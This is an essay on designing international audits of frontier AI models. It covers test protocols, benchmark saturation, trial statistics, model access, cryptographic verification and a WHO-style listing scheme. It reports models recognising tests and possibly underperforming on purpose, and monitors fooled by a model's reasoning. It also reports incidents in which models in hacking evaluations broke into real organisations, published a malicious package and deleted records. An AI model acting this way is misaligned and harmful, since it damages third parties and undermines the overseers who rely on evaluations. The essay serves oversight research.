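An audit of dangerous capabilities should measure what a model can do when used by a skilled person. Suppose a full audit is required when a model scores at least 80% on a hacking test, and a model scores 70% with one setup and 100% with another. If the developer can choose the setup after seeing both scores, it will choose the one that gives 70% and avoid the audit. The protocol must therefore specify in advance the model version, its tools and memory, how much it may reason, how many attempts it gets and who grades the results. It must also specify which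 score counts, and for dangerous capabilities that should be the highest one.

A fixed protocol can underestimate a model's abilities, so auditors could run the fixed test first and then spend a set number of days trying to get a higher score by any method. They would report both results and the time they spent.

### Why tests need replacing

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, was once one of the most widely quoted tests of AI. OpenAI helped create it in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), the company retired it in February 2026 because models had seen some of the problems during training and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Leaked problems raise scores and faulty checks lower them, so nobody can correct a score without knowing the size of each effect.

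A test can also become less useful simply because models improve. On the standard setup, OpenAI's official ARC-AGI-3 score rose from 7.8% in July 2026 to 62.7% in September. By November, eight months after the test's launch, ARC Prize listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. Scores that close to the maximum are little help in judging which model is stronger.

The same thing is happening to tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from its predecessor's 78.5%. The benchmark tests whether a model can turn known security holes into working attacks. OpenAI also built a version using only holes from the previous three months, because models might have learned about older ones in training.

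A perfect score on a capability test shows that a model has the ability, but not how much further the ability goes, so auditors would need harder tasks to test for a higher threshold. Using new tasks also makes results difficult to compare over time, since the new set may be easier or harder than the old one. Auditors could measure the difference by running a few older models on both sets.

### How many clean trials are enough

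OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its instructions allow. The previous model, without its production safeguards, attacked something beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a large improvement, but the precision of the 0% figure depends on the number of trials.

Suppose a model fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

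(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | 100 |

To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, auditors need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the model fails once, the upper limit on its failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so auditors would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim.

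Grading transcripts by hand would take a lot of staff time. If a person needs five minutes to check each transcript, 30,000 transcripts take 2,500 hours, or more than 60 working weeks. The earlier staffing example allowed 96 person-weeks for an entire audit. AI graders would be much cheaper, but if they caught only 70% of failures, 300 trials with no detected failures would support an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.4% instead of 1%.

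Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent either. Suppose auditors get their 300 trials by running 30 tasks ten times each. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the trials contain roughly as much information as 55 independent ones, and the limit rises above 5%.

Even a large, independent sample shows only how a product handles the kind of use the sample represents. Auditors might test the Kenyan hospitals' product on 30,000 tidy notes in standard Swahili, while doctors abbreviate, misspell and switch into English mid-sentence. Attackers are a bigger problem because they do not choose prompts at random. If one prompt in 10,000 gets past a safeguard, someone who finds it can use it every day and share it with others. The 3/n rule is therefore useful for estimating ordinary faults but gives very little assurance about deliberate misuse.

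### When a model recognises the test

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In the third joint test, one agent was told to create a fake identity and use it to apply for a US Social Security number. It complied, and added that such simulations should be used responsibly. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which the two models seemed to detect that their surroundings were simulated. They attributed many, but not all, of these cases to unrealistic tools.

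A model that believes it is being tested can distort an audit in either direction. It may behave better than it does in real use, as drivers slow down near a speed camera, and the audit will then overstate its safety. Or it may do something harmful because it has concluded that nothing around it is real, and the audit may then understate its safety. Tests of capability have a similar problem, since a model could do badly on purpose. A low score on a hacking test is therefore weaker evidence that a model can't hack than a high score is that it can.

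Auditors can make their tests more realistic, change the clues in a transcript that suggest a test to see whether the model's behaviour changes, and compare the results with records of real use. They can also count how often a model mentions being in a test, although models do not always write down everything that affects their decisions. If doubts remain, the report should conclude only that the model behaved safely in tests it may have recognised, because a stronger conclusion would be misleading.

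### Tests that reached real systems

Several tests caused real damage in 2026. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during these tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer analysis.

All four incidents happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

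- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. It had recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
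- An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the exercise from earlier points, the model usually continued the attack.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its audits before release had given no warning of misconduct this severe. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. A later search of some 481 million found nothing else as serious. This is a developer's account of its own models, but Anthropic has agreed to give the evaluator METR wide access for an independent investigation.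 The change in Anthropic's explanation gives auditors good reason to ask for the transcripts as well as the developer's summary.

Anthropic then recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

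Public testers can make such mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Britain's AI Security Institute reported its own incident in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had given the model internet access on purpose.

An international auditor would have even more to lose. A test in London or Vienna could damage a bank in Nairobi, and if the inspectors had the legal immunity that UN staff usually have, the bank might struggle to get compensation. States should agree on rules for the test environment before the first audit. Anthropic now asks its partners to follow several that would be a good start:

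- Run hacking tests in a sealed environment without internet access, and check the seal before every evaluation.
- Before the real test, have the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirm that the task has a solution. Models often look for other ways to finish an impossible task.
- Tell the model what it may and may not touch. "You should not access the internet" is safer than "You do not have internet access", which may be false.
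- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and stop the test if it goes out of bounds.

Monitoring only a model's reasoning would not be enough. One set of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An international body should also require testers to keep full transcripts, warn affected organisations quickly and set aside money to cover damage.

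Sealing a test makes it safer but less realistic, so the model is more likely to recognise it as a test. Some hacking tests also need the internet. Auditors could use sealed environments for most tests and allow internet access only with live supervision and the agreement of the state where the test takes place.

### Who would own and update the test set

Developers can train their models on test questions they know, but if a government keeps the questions secret, others have to trust it. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes a useful compromise. The organisers report the best scores only on unpublished task sets, which reduces the risk that models have already seen the answers. For ARC-AGI-2, at least two members of the public also solved each task before it was included. Having people solve the tasks first would probably have caught the wrong file name in the joint hacking test.

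Test questions are harder to keep secret when a model is closed, because testers normally have to send them to the developer's computers, which risks exposing the questions each time they are used. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute wants evaluators to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold sensitive material, such as hacking tasks and successful jailbreaks. An international body could likewise publish its scoring rules and some sample tasks and keep the rest secret.

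The technical body that runs the audits would be the best owner of the tests. It could maintain the common protocol and a core set of tasks, while national institutes could write modules in their own languages, as Kenya's did on a small scale for the agent test. Each institute could keep its module secret until it was needed, so that a single leak would not expose the whole set. Rivals such as the United States and China could hold separate secret modules and run them on each other's published models. But a state might write tasks that favor its own developers, so an institute from another country should review every module.

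Updates would need a permanent budget. Suppose the set has 1,000 tasks and the body replaces a quarter of them every three months. If each task takes two days to write, translate and check, the work would occupy about nine full-time people, compared with the 65 auditors in the earlier example. Biology tasks that need laboratory experts would cost much more. The body's technical staff should not need a vote of member states to replace a task early if it leaks or is faulty, or to add harder tasks when most leading models pass.

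## Access to models without giving away secrets

Developers want to hide nearly everything about their models from auditors, because a leaked file of weights gives a rival the whole model and a leaked training method can be almost as valuable. Auditors also want to hide their test questions from developers. However, an auditor can conclude less about a model when its developer reveals less.

### What each kind of access allows

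| What the auditor gets | What the auditor can find out | What may still go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| The public interface | What customers and ordinary attackers can get from the product | Abilities behind the safeguards |
| An interface with safeguards off | Roughly what the model could do for someone who got past them | Abilities that testers failed to bring out or the model hid |
| The model's written reasoning and internal activity | Signs that it recognised a test or held back | Anything that leaves no readable trace |
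| The weights | What a thief could do by retraining the model | How the developer made it, and what other models exist |
| Training records | What data and compute went into it, and whether it saw the test questions | Training runs missing from the records |
| Staff interviews | Whether people follow the written rules | What staff don't know or won't tell |

Internal activity is the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, which researchers can partly interpret. Specialists call access through an ordinary interface "black-box", a partial view of the model's internals "grey-box" and a full view "white-box".

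*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) suggests basing the level of access on how much the model has changed. Black-box access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update, while a large jump in capability might call for grey-box access and substantial information. This is sensible, but somebody has to know how large the jump is before the audit.

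Even full access to one model can mislead auditors. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers keep many versions, including research models, cheaper variants and copies adapted for particular customers. Auditors could spend months studying the flagship model while the Kenyan hospitals use a smaller one that nobody has examined.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", which tell readers how much weight an audit can bear. The cost estimates are very uncertain.

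| Level | Evidence | Example of a claim | What could still escape | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks of tests on several versions, with filters on and off; some documents and interviews | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with new cyberattacks | Abilities that are hard to bring out; undisclosed models; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months of grey-box tests; samples of training logs; records of compute and decisions; wider interviews | Auditors reproduced the developer's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
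| 3. High | Years of monitoring, with white-box access to all models and access to all relevant staff | No undisclosed training run exceeded the agreed size | Tampered monitoring or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Tamper-evident records on all systems, surprise visits, several independent teams | The developer kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Evasion methods that no designer foresaw | Several million dollars a year |

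The paper recommends level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 soon for the leading developers. Thirty audits at level 2 would cost at least $30 million, close to the €32 million a year for 65 auditors in the earlier staffing example.

Level 4 is meant for cases such as checking an agreement between the United States and China, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered it infeasible but thought it might be ready in late 2027 if large investments began soon. An international system that started next year could therefore catch careless developers and some dishonest ones, but it could not be relied on to catch a state determined to hide a model.

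### What METR saw at Anthropic

The best recent example of deep access is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which the nonprofit evaluator studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's staff worked from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The study took about 28 person-weeks. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

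*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic offered, which included data on each stage of training and the compute used, benchmark scores for internal models, analyses of how much AI sped up the work, and forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. This arrangement resembles a level 2 audit in its documents and interviews, but it lacks the testing.

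METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9 times, and other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

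In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. A private version of the report added that the true speedup might plausibly exceed a factor of two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Someone with only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

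Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that these details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

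Anthropic's reason for the redactions is fair. A report that explained which methods had sped up progress would help rivals copy them, a bad outcome for anyone worried about the pace of AI. But a company could give the same reason for redacting evidence that is merely embarrassing, and readers could not tell the difference. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. A second auditor with the same access could check it, which is another reason for repeat audits like those that worked in Gujarat.

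Readers who get only a conclusion cannot judge whether the evidence supports it, as an earlier review illustrates. In May 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that the evidence in Anthropic's report did not establish this. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no".

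Anthropic has since gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have workspace and company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

### Why an international team would get less

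A UN or OECD team would face obstacles that an American nonprofit mostly avoids. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may limit what foreign nationals can see. In June 2026 President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its advanced models on national security grounds, according to a Reuters report in News Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Access returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare. If an international inspectorate had been halfway through an audit, most of its staff would have had to stop work.

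The order led G7 leaders, meeting in France that month, to discuss a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries or companies access to advanced American models. The stated purpose was to help them build better cyber defences. Partners would therefore be able to use the models, but auditors need much more access than that. Still, the trusted countries would be a natural source of auditors, and the list of them would probably closely resemble the OECD's membership.

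Trade secrets are also harder to protect when international officials inspect models themselves. A national inspector who sells a training method can go to prison at home, but a UN inspector might be harder to prosecute and could later return to a country with competing developers. If the international body certified national regulators instead, its officials would mostly not see these secrets.

Some findings are also secret themselves. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work, an auditor needs to know how such weapons work, and states classify that knowledge. An American official with clearance could report that the advice was useless but could not explain why to a colleague from Kenya. If a model finds a previously unknown security hole in widely used software during a hacking test, the auditor will want to warn the software's maker, but an intelligence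 agency may want to keep it secret for its own use.

An audit report can also help people misuse a model. If it includes the Swahili prompts that defeat the model's safeguards, readers can use them. Withholding the details until the developer has fixed the fault works for a model that stays on the developer's computers, but it works badly for one whose weights are public, because people who have downloaded it can keep the faulty version.

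A UN or OECD team might still get some of what METR got. The American government does not object to outside evaluators as such. Anthropic mentions a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. But a company chose to give METR access, and even inspectors with a legal right of entry could see controlled information only if American law allowed it. A small, vetted OECD team drawn from American allies could perhaps see much of what METR saw, with heavier redactions. A UN team that included Chinese and Russian inspectors almost certainly could not, at least under the current administration.

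### Rooms, teams and summaries

The simplest protection is to have auditors work in the developer's offices on monitored computers and let nothing leave without permission. Companies considering a merger already use such "clean rooms" to examine each other's accounts. However, the developer may be able to watch the tests and learn the questions, so Brundage and colleagues want test environments that the audited company cannot observe or influence.

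A secure facility in a neutral state, say Switzerland, would seem fairer to countries that distrust the developer's government. But if it held copies of the weights, it would need many specialised chips, each transfer would probably count as an export, and thieves could target several rivals' models in one building. It would be safer to bring in only evidence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes such a design. Devices on a data centre's network cables capture the traffic, and the operator commits to the records before anyone knows which will be checked. Examiners then draw a random sample and study it on computers with no outside connection. The host state still could not force an American or Chinese developer to take part.

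Mixed teams can divide knowledge of a model among auditors who do not fully trust each other. One auditor might see the training data and another the security systems, so that neither could rebuild the model. Brundage and colleagues doubt that competing governments will give each other deep access, though they note that mutual inspections of missile sites are a precedent. They suggest using independent auditors as go-betweens, and for level 4 they want several separately chosen teams, possibly with security clearances. Finding enough people would be difficult, since someone reviewing a test of whether a model can help make biological weapons would need a clearance, expertise in biology and a nationality acceptable to both sides.

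States that cannot see any of the evidence would have to rely on the auditors' conclusion, which should at least identify the model version, the access the auditors had, what they requested but did not get, and whether redactions affected the finding. Kenya might learn, for instance, that a model stayed below the agreed hacking threshold with its safeguards off, but that the developer had withheld its training records. A developer with something to hide would do best to refuse access unless refusal counted against it. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

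### A fingerprint for the audited model

All these arrangements require people to trust other people. Cryptography and special hardware could replace part of that trust. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), the political feasibility of international AI agreements can depend on whether states can check each other's compliance.

One thing they could confirm is that customers get the model that the auditors examined. A cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, does this in four steps:

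1. At the audit, a computer runs the file of weights through a public formula, which turns any file into a short string of characters.
2. The auditor publishes the string. Nobody can work back from it to the weights.
3. Later, an inspector has the same formula run on the copy in the data centre, for example the one in Ireland that serves the Kenyan hospitals.
4. If the strings match, the files are identical. Changing a single number in the weights would produce a completely different string.

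Fingerprinting the weights file costs almost nothing, but it covers only that file. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Fable, it disclosed that a classifier would screen for people using the model to develop frontier language models, which its terms did not allow, and that the model's performance would then silently get worse. A fingerprint of the weights would not reveal a classifier that runs beside them, so the fingerprint should also cover the filters, the standing instructions and the software that routes requests to models.

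Developers also compress models to run them more cheaply. A compressed copy has a different fingerprint even if it behaves almost identically, so auditors would have to test and register each version. Somebody also has to make sure the computer in Ireland is fingerprinting the file it actually uses, not a clean copy kept for inspectors.

### A processor that runs the test and signs the result

A protected processor helps with that last problem. It has a sealed area, often called a secure enclave, whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes the same idea as a way to protect users' data and model weights, which stay encrypted except inside servers that can prove themselves trustworthy. An audit could use it like this:

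1. The auditor and the developer agree on a test program, and both inspect its code.
2. The developer sends in the weights in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the questions.
3. The processor takes fingerprints of everything it has loaded, unlocks the files inside the sealed area and runs the test.
4. It releases only the score and the fingerprints, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
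5. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's public records.

Software from the nonprofit OpenMined lets an auditor question a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. It has been tested with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute on Nvidia H100 chips, but Brundage and colleagues report that the trials involved only small systems that were not in commercial use.

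Everyone also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. China might reasonably doubt a signature from an American chip, and the United States would doubt one from a Chinese chip. At level 4, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors take sample chips apart to look for tampering. The agreed program must also release very little, because printing full answers could leak the questions to the developer or dangerous instructions to the auditor.

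### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything more. Suppose you have a red ball and a green ball, and a colour-blind friend doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind their back, swaps them or doesn't, and asks you whether the balls have changed places. If the balls were identical, you would have to guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, the friend can be confident that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

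For an AI model, the statement to be proved is that specific weights produced a specific reply. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a system in which the provider first commits to a model by publishing something like a fingerprint of it. The provider can then attach a proof to each reply, which the customer checks against the commitment without learning anything about the weights.

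The obstacle has been cost. *DiFR* (2025) cites a 2024 system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the weights. If every new word-fragment (a token) needed its own pass, a 2,000-token reply would take about 18 days. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists a more recent system that proves 86 to 174 tokens a minute. FlashProve is much faster. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives these measurements for Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token:

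| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model, once | About 39 minutes |
| Producing proofs on one H100 chip | About 110 tokens per second |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 on one |
| Computing cost compared with running the model normally | About 72 times, or 94 at the heaviest load |

This would be practical for an audit. The 30,000 trials in the earlier example, at 1,024 tokens each, come to about 31 million tokens. One chip would need a little over three days to prove them all, and one server about six days to check them. Tests of agents would be slower, since a transcript of a million tokens would take about two and a half hours to prove, if the system could handle one that long. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that a rival system, Attestable, accepts at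 most 16,000 tokens of context.

Proving every reply to every customer would multiply a provider's computing bill by 72, and no provider will do that. The hospitals could instead keep all their replies and later ask for proofs of a random few, when it is too late for the provider to change which model it used. By the same arithmetic as for clean trials, 300 random checks would have about a 95% chance of catching a provider that secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of replies. Proving one reply in a thousand would add roughly 7% to the computing bill. Kenya's regulator could do the checking on an ordinary computer, without permission from anyone in Washington. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) go further and replace the full proof with a lighter check based on sampling.

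The software needs checking too. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the published paper, the formally verified protocol and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand. An international body would be wise to have its own experts do this before relying on a tool that a developer helped to write.

Proofs about training are much less advanced. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, proving one step of a low-compute form of retraining takes two to four minutes on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Training a model takes a very large number of steps. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids this problem by certifying the outcome of training with a single pass through the finished model, but its proof does not follow the training step by step. Its prototype takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce a proof and under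 half a second to check it, though the benchmarks used synthetic inputs.

None of these methods can show that a developer has declared all its models. A company could prove that every reply came from the audited model and still be training a more dangerous one elsewhere. To detect undeclared models, auditors would have to account for the company's chips and electricity, talk to its staff and give whistleblowers a safe way to contact them.

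## What follows from an audit finding

An international audit body could find a dangerous fault in a model and have no power to make the developer fix it. The World Health Organization (WHO) has worked under a similar limit since 1987. It assesses medicines, vaccines and other health products but cannot license or ban them. Manufacturers still correct the faults it finds, mainly because large buyers choose from its list of products that meet its standards.

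### How WHO checks medicines

The programme, called prequalification, began by checking vaccines for UNICEF, the UN children's agency, and WHO added medicines in 2001. By the end of 2025 it had listed more than 1,700 products, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). WHO judges that 70% of countries have inadequate or weak systems for regulating medicines and vaccines, so their governments depend on checks made elsewhere, much as Kenya's government would depend on them for AI models.

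A medicine goes through five steps:

1. The manufacturer confirms that WHO has invited applications for that type of medicine and sends in a dossier of data.
2. WHO screens the dossier for gaps, and experts assess it.
3. Inspectors check the factories and the laboratories that ran the clinical studies. WHO can rely on another regulator's recent inspection.
4. WHO lists the medicine, as made at named sites, and publishes summaries of the assessment and inspections.
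5. The manufacturer reports later changes, and WHO inspects again at intervals.

A full assessment costs the manufacturer $27,500, plus $22,000 a year once the medicine is listed, according to WHO's *Prequalification Procedures and Fees*. If a strict national regulator has already approved the medicine, a shorter assessment costs $6,600, plus $5,500 a year. The $27,500 fee is less than a tenth of what Brundage and colleagues estimate for the cheapest AI audit.

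Fees pay for only about 30% of the WHO Prequalification programme. Rethink Priorities' *An overview of WHO Prequalification* estimates the total budget at $30–40 million a year, roughly what 65 AI auditors might cost, with about half coming from the health agency Unitaid and a fifth from the Gates Foundation. Health Policy Watch quotes a report that found the programme had too few staff for "even essential duties" as applications increased during the pandemic.

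Under WHO's procedure for biological medicines (WHO, 2021), a listing does not replace approval by national authorities. WHO accepts no liability for harm and forbids companies to use the listing in advertising. It also tells buyers to make their own further checks, for example on the supplier's finances.

### Who makes a listing matter

The Global Fund, which finances treatment for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, requires the medicines it pays for to have either WHO prequalification or a strict regulator's approval, according to *Ensuring access to life-saving medicines as countries shift from Global Fund support* (2019). Rules like this give manufacturers a strong reason to let inspectors in. *Impact Assessment of WHO Prequalification and Systems Supporting Activities* (2019) puts the donor-funded market for listed products at about $3.5 billion. For malaria and standard tuberculosis medicines,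 prequalification alone gave access to about 90% of that market by value.

The same assessment estimates that each dollar spent on the programme helps save $30–40, because more manufacturers compete and prices fall. A second assessment, summarised by WHO (2023), gives the same figure for 2018 to 2022, while TB Online reports a study that put the saving at $170. The gap suggests the result depends heavily on the method. Unitaid, a major funder, asked for the 2019 assessment, and the assessors interviewed manufacturers, regulators and buyers but no patients. The evidence that buyers rely on the list is strong, but the savings figures do not show how many bad medicines the checks kept out.

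Under a collaborative procedure, national regulators can also receive WHO's full reports in confidence and use them to decide faster. Approval after prequalification could once take two years. In 2017 it took 93 days on average for medicines in this procedure, though only about half of the approvals met the 90-day target. During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 170 states and territories relied on WHO's emergency listings.

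An AI body could copy this for products like the one that ranks patients in Kenya. Health ministries and donors would agree to buy only listed versions, and each product's maker would press the developer of the underlying model to cooperate. But donors buy very little of what frontier developers sell, whereas they buy a large share of the world's malaria medicines. A list would therefore influence products made for public services in poorer countries much more than the frontier models inside them.

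This influence also depends on buyers acting together. Between October 2016 and October 2018, 21 countries paid more for tuberculosis drugs and tests than they would have through a pooled purchasing scheme. The United States plans to cut its funding for health supplies after the 2026 fiscal year, though it will also support pooled purchasing, according to KFF's *The America First Global Health Strategy and Pooled Procurement* (2026). If each government bought separately, the list would affect purchases only where governments chose to use it.

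Insurers could also put pressure on developers. Some have started to exclude harm caused by AI from their general policies, while others sell separate cover. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly which exclusions to allow, and to require developers that sell to them to carry explicit AI cover. A bad audit could then raise a developer's premium. Insurance is better suited to fairly ordinary losses, such as those from a hospital product that misranks patients, than to the poorly understood risks of developing a frontier model.

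Publicising a finding puts pressure on a developer through its customers and investors, so it does little against one that sells nothing. Brundage and colleagues mention Safe Superintelligence Inc. as a company that does not prioritise outside customers. Buyers and insurers would also have little influence over it, and only a government with legal power over the company could act on a finding.

### From a draft to a published finding

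Suppose auditors find that certain Swahili prompts get the hospitals' model to help with break-ins. WHO's *What We Do* sets out how the organisation handles comparable findings about factories, and an AI body could adapt most of its rules:

| Stage | WHO's rule | A possible rule for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | 30 days from the inspection | Ten working days, or 48 hours if the danger is urgent |
| Decision | WHO grades the faults and releases the report | Staff outside the audit team check the evidence and decide |
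| Publication | Immediate if data were falsified or the public is at risk | The same, without details that would help attackers |
| Correction | WHO inspects again before lifting a notice | Auditors retest the corrected version |
| Appeal | An answer within 15 days, then the department's director | An outside panel decides within 15 days |

WHO calls a fault critical if it has led, or could well lead, to a harmful product. Major faults are less serious, but several smaller faults can together count as a major one. For AI, a model giving working help with a biological weapon would be a critical fault, while testing the wrong model version would usually be a major one. If a manufacturer responds late or inadequately to the findings, or refuses an inspection, WHO can issue a "notice of concern", which warns buyers as well as the manufacturer. In more serious cases, WHO can suspend a product.

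The developer should be able to correct factual errors and add evidence, but not to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose recording the developer's objections and the auditors' answers in the final report, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration. WHO's appeals process is less independent, because the inspection team responds to an appeal first, followed by the director of the same department. A critical finding about an AI model should stay public during an appeal, marked as disputed, or developers would appeal to gain time.

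WHO owns its reports and can publish them even if the manufacturer withdraws its application. An AI body should insist on the same right, since a developer that saw an unfavorable draft could otherwise block publication by withdrawing from the audit.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the developer's board and some regulators, a lightly redacted version to other relevant government bodies, and a summary that the auditor confirms is fair to the public. In an international system, Kenya's regulator should get at least the lightly redacted version, because a public summary might leave out the model's faults in Swahili.

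### What form the conclusion should take

| Form | Best use | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | A buyer's decision | A pass means the model is safe for any purpose |
| Graded opinion | Showing doubts and missing evidence | Two models with the same grade are equally safe |
| List of defects with deadlines | Getting faults fixed | A model with no open defects has no faults |
| Report without a verdict | Experts who can judge the evidence | The auditors found nothing serious |

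A pass-or-fail list is easy to use, but it does not show why a product is missing. Its maker may have failed, withdrawn or never applied. WHO reduces this ambiguity by also publishing notices about serious failures.

Financial auditors can accept a company's accounts, accept them with stated exceptions, reject them, or decline to give an opinion because they could not get enough evidence. The last option would be particularly useful for AI audits. When a developer withholds its training records, a pass would be misleading, but a fail would suggest that the auditors had found a danger.

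Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels describe how strong an audit's evidence is, so an audit at any level can find a model safe or dangerous. A developer could still advertise "level 2" as if it were a safety rating, which is a good reason to copy WHO's ban on promotional use.

The most useful report would give a separate conclusion on each claim, state the assurance level, and list defects and deadlines. Buyers could then set their own pass marks. A Kenyan hospital might reject a model because of weak Swahili safeguards, while a Norwegian bank could reasonably accept the same model.

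### Wrong passes and wrong failures

WHO faced both kinds of error in 2004. In May it removed two HIV medicines made by the Indian company Cipla from its prequalification list, according to MSF Access Campaign's *Two Cipla AIDS Drugs Removed from WHO Prequalification List*. In August it removed three products made by Ranbaxy, another Indian company, after an inspection of the outside laboratory that had compared them with the original drugs. The laboratory's records did not match the results sent to WHO. In November, Ranbaxy withdrew its other seven HIV medicines to retest them, according to aidsmap's *Ranbaxy announces withdrawal of all generic ARVs from WHO list*.

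Manufacturing Chemist's *WHO removes three more AIDS drugs from prequalified list* reports that WHO had not routinely inspected such laboratories. WHO had therefore listed medicines based on data that nobody had checked at the source. An AI auditor that accepts results from a developer's testing partner would take the same risk.

There was no evidence that the pills were substandard, and losing them could harm patients. WHO told patients to switch to other listed medicines, but to keep taking the delisted ones if they had no alternative, because stopping treatment was more dangerous. Ranbaxy's South African partner left the tender for the national treatment programme, so only two generic manufacturers remained in it. Seven of Ranbaxy's medicines returned to the list after new tests, according to aidsmap's *Ranbaxy says seven ARV products are back on WHO list*.

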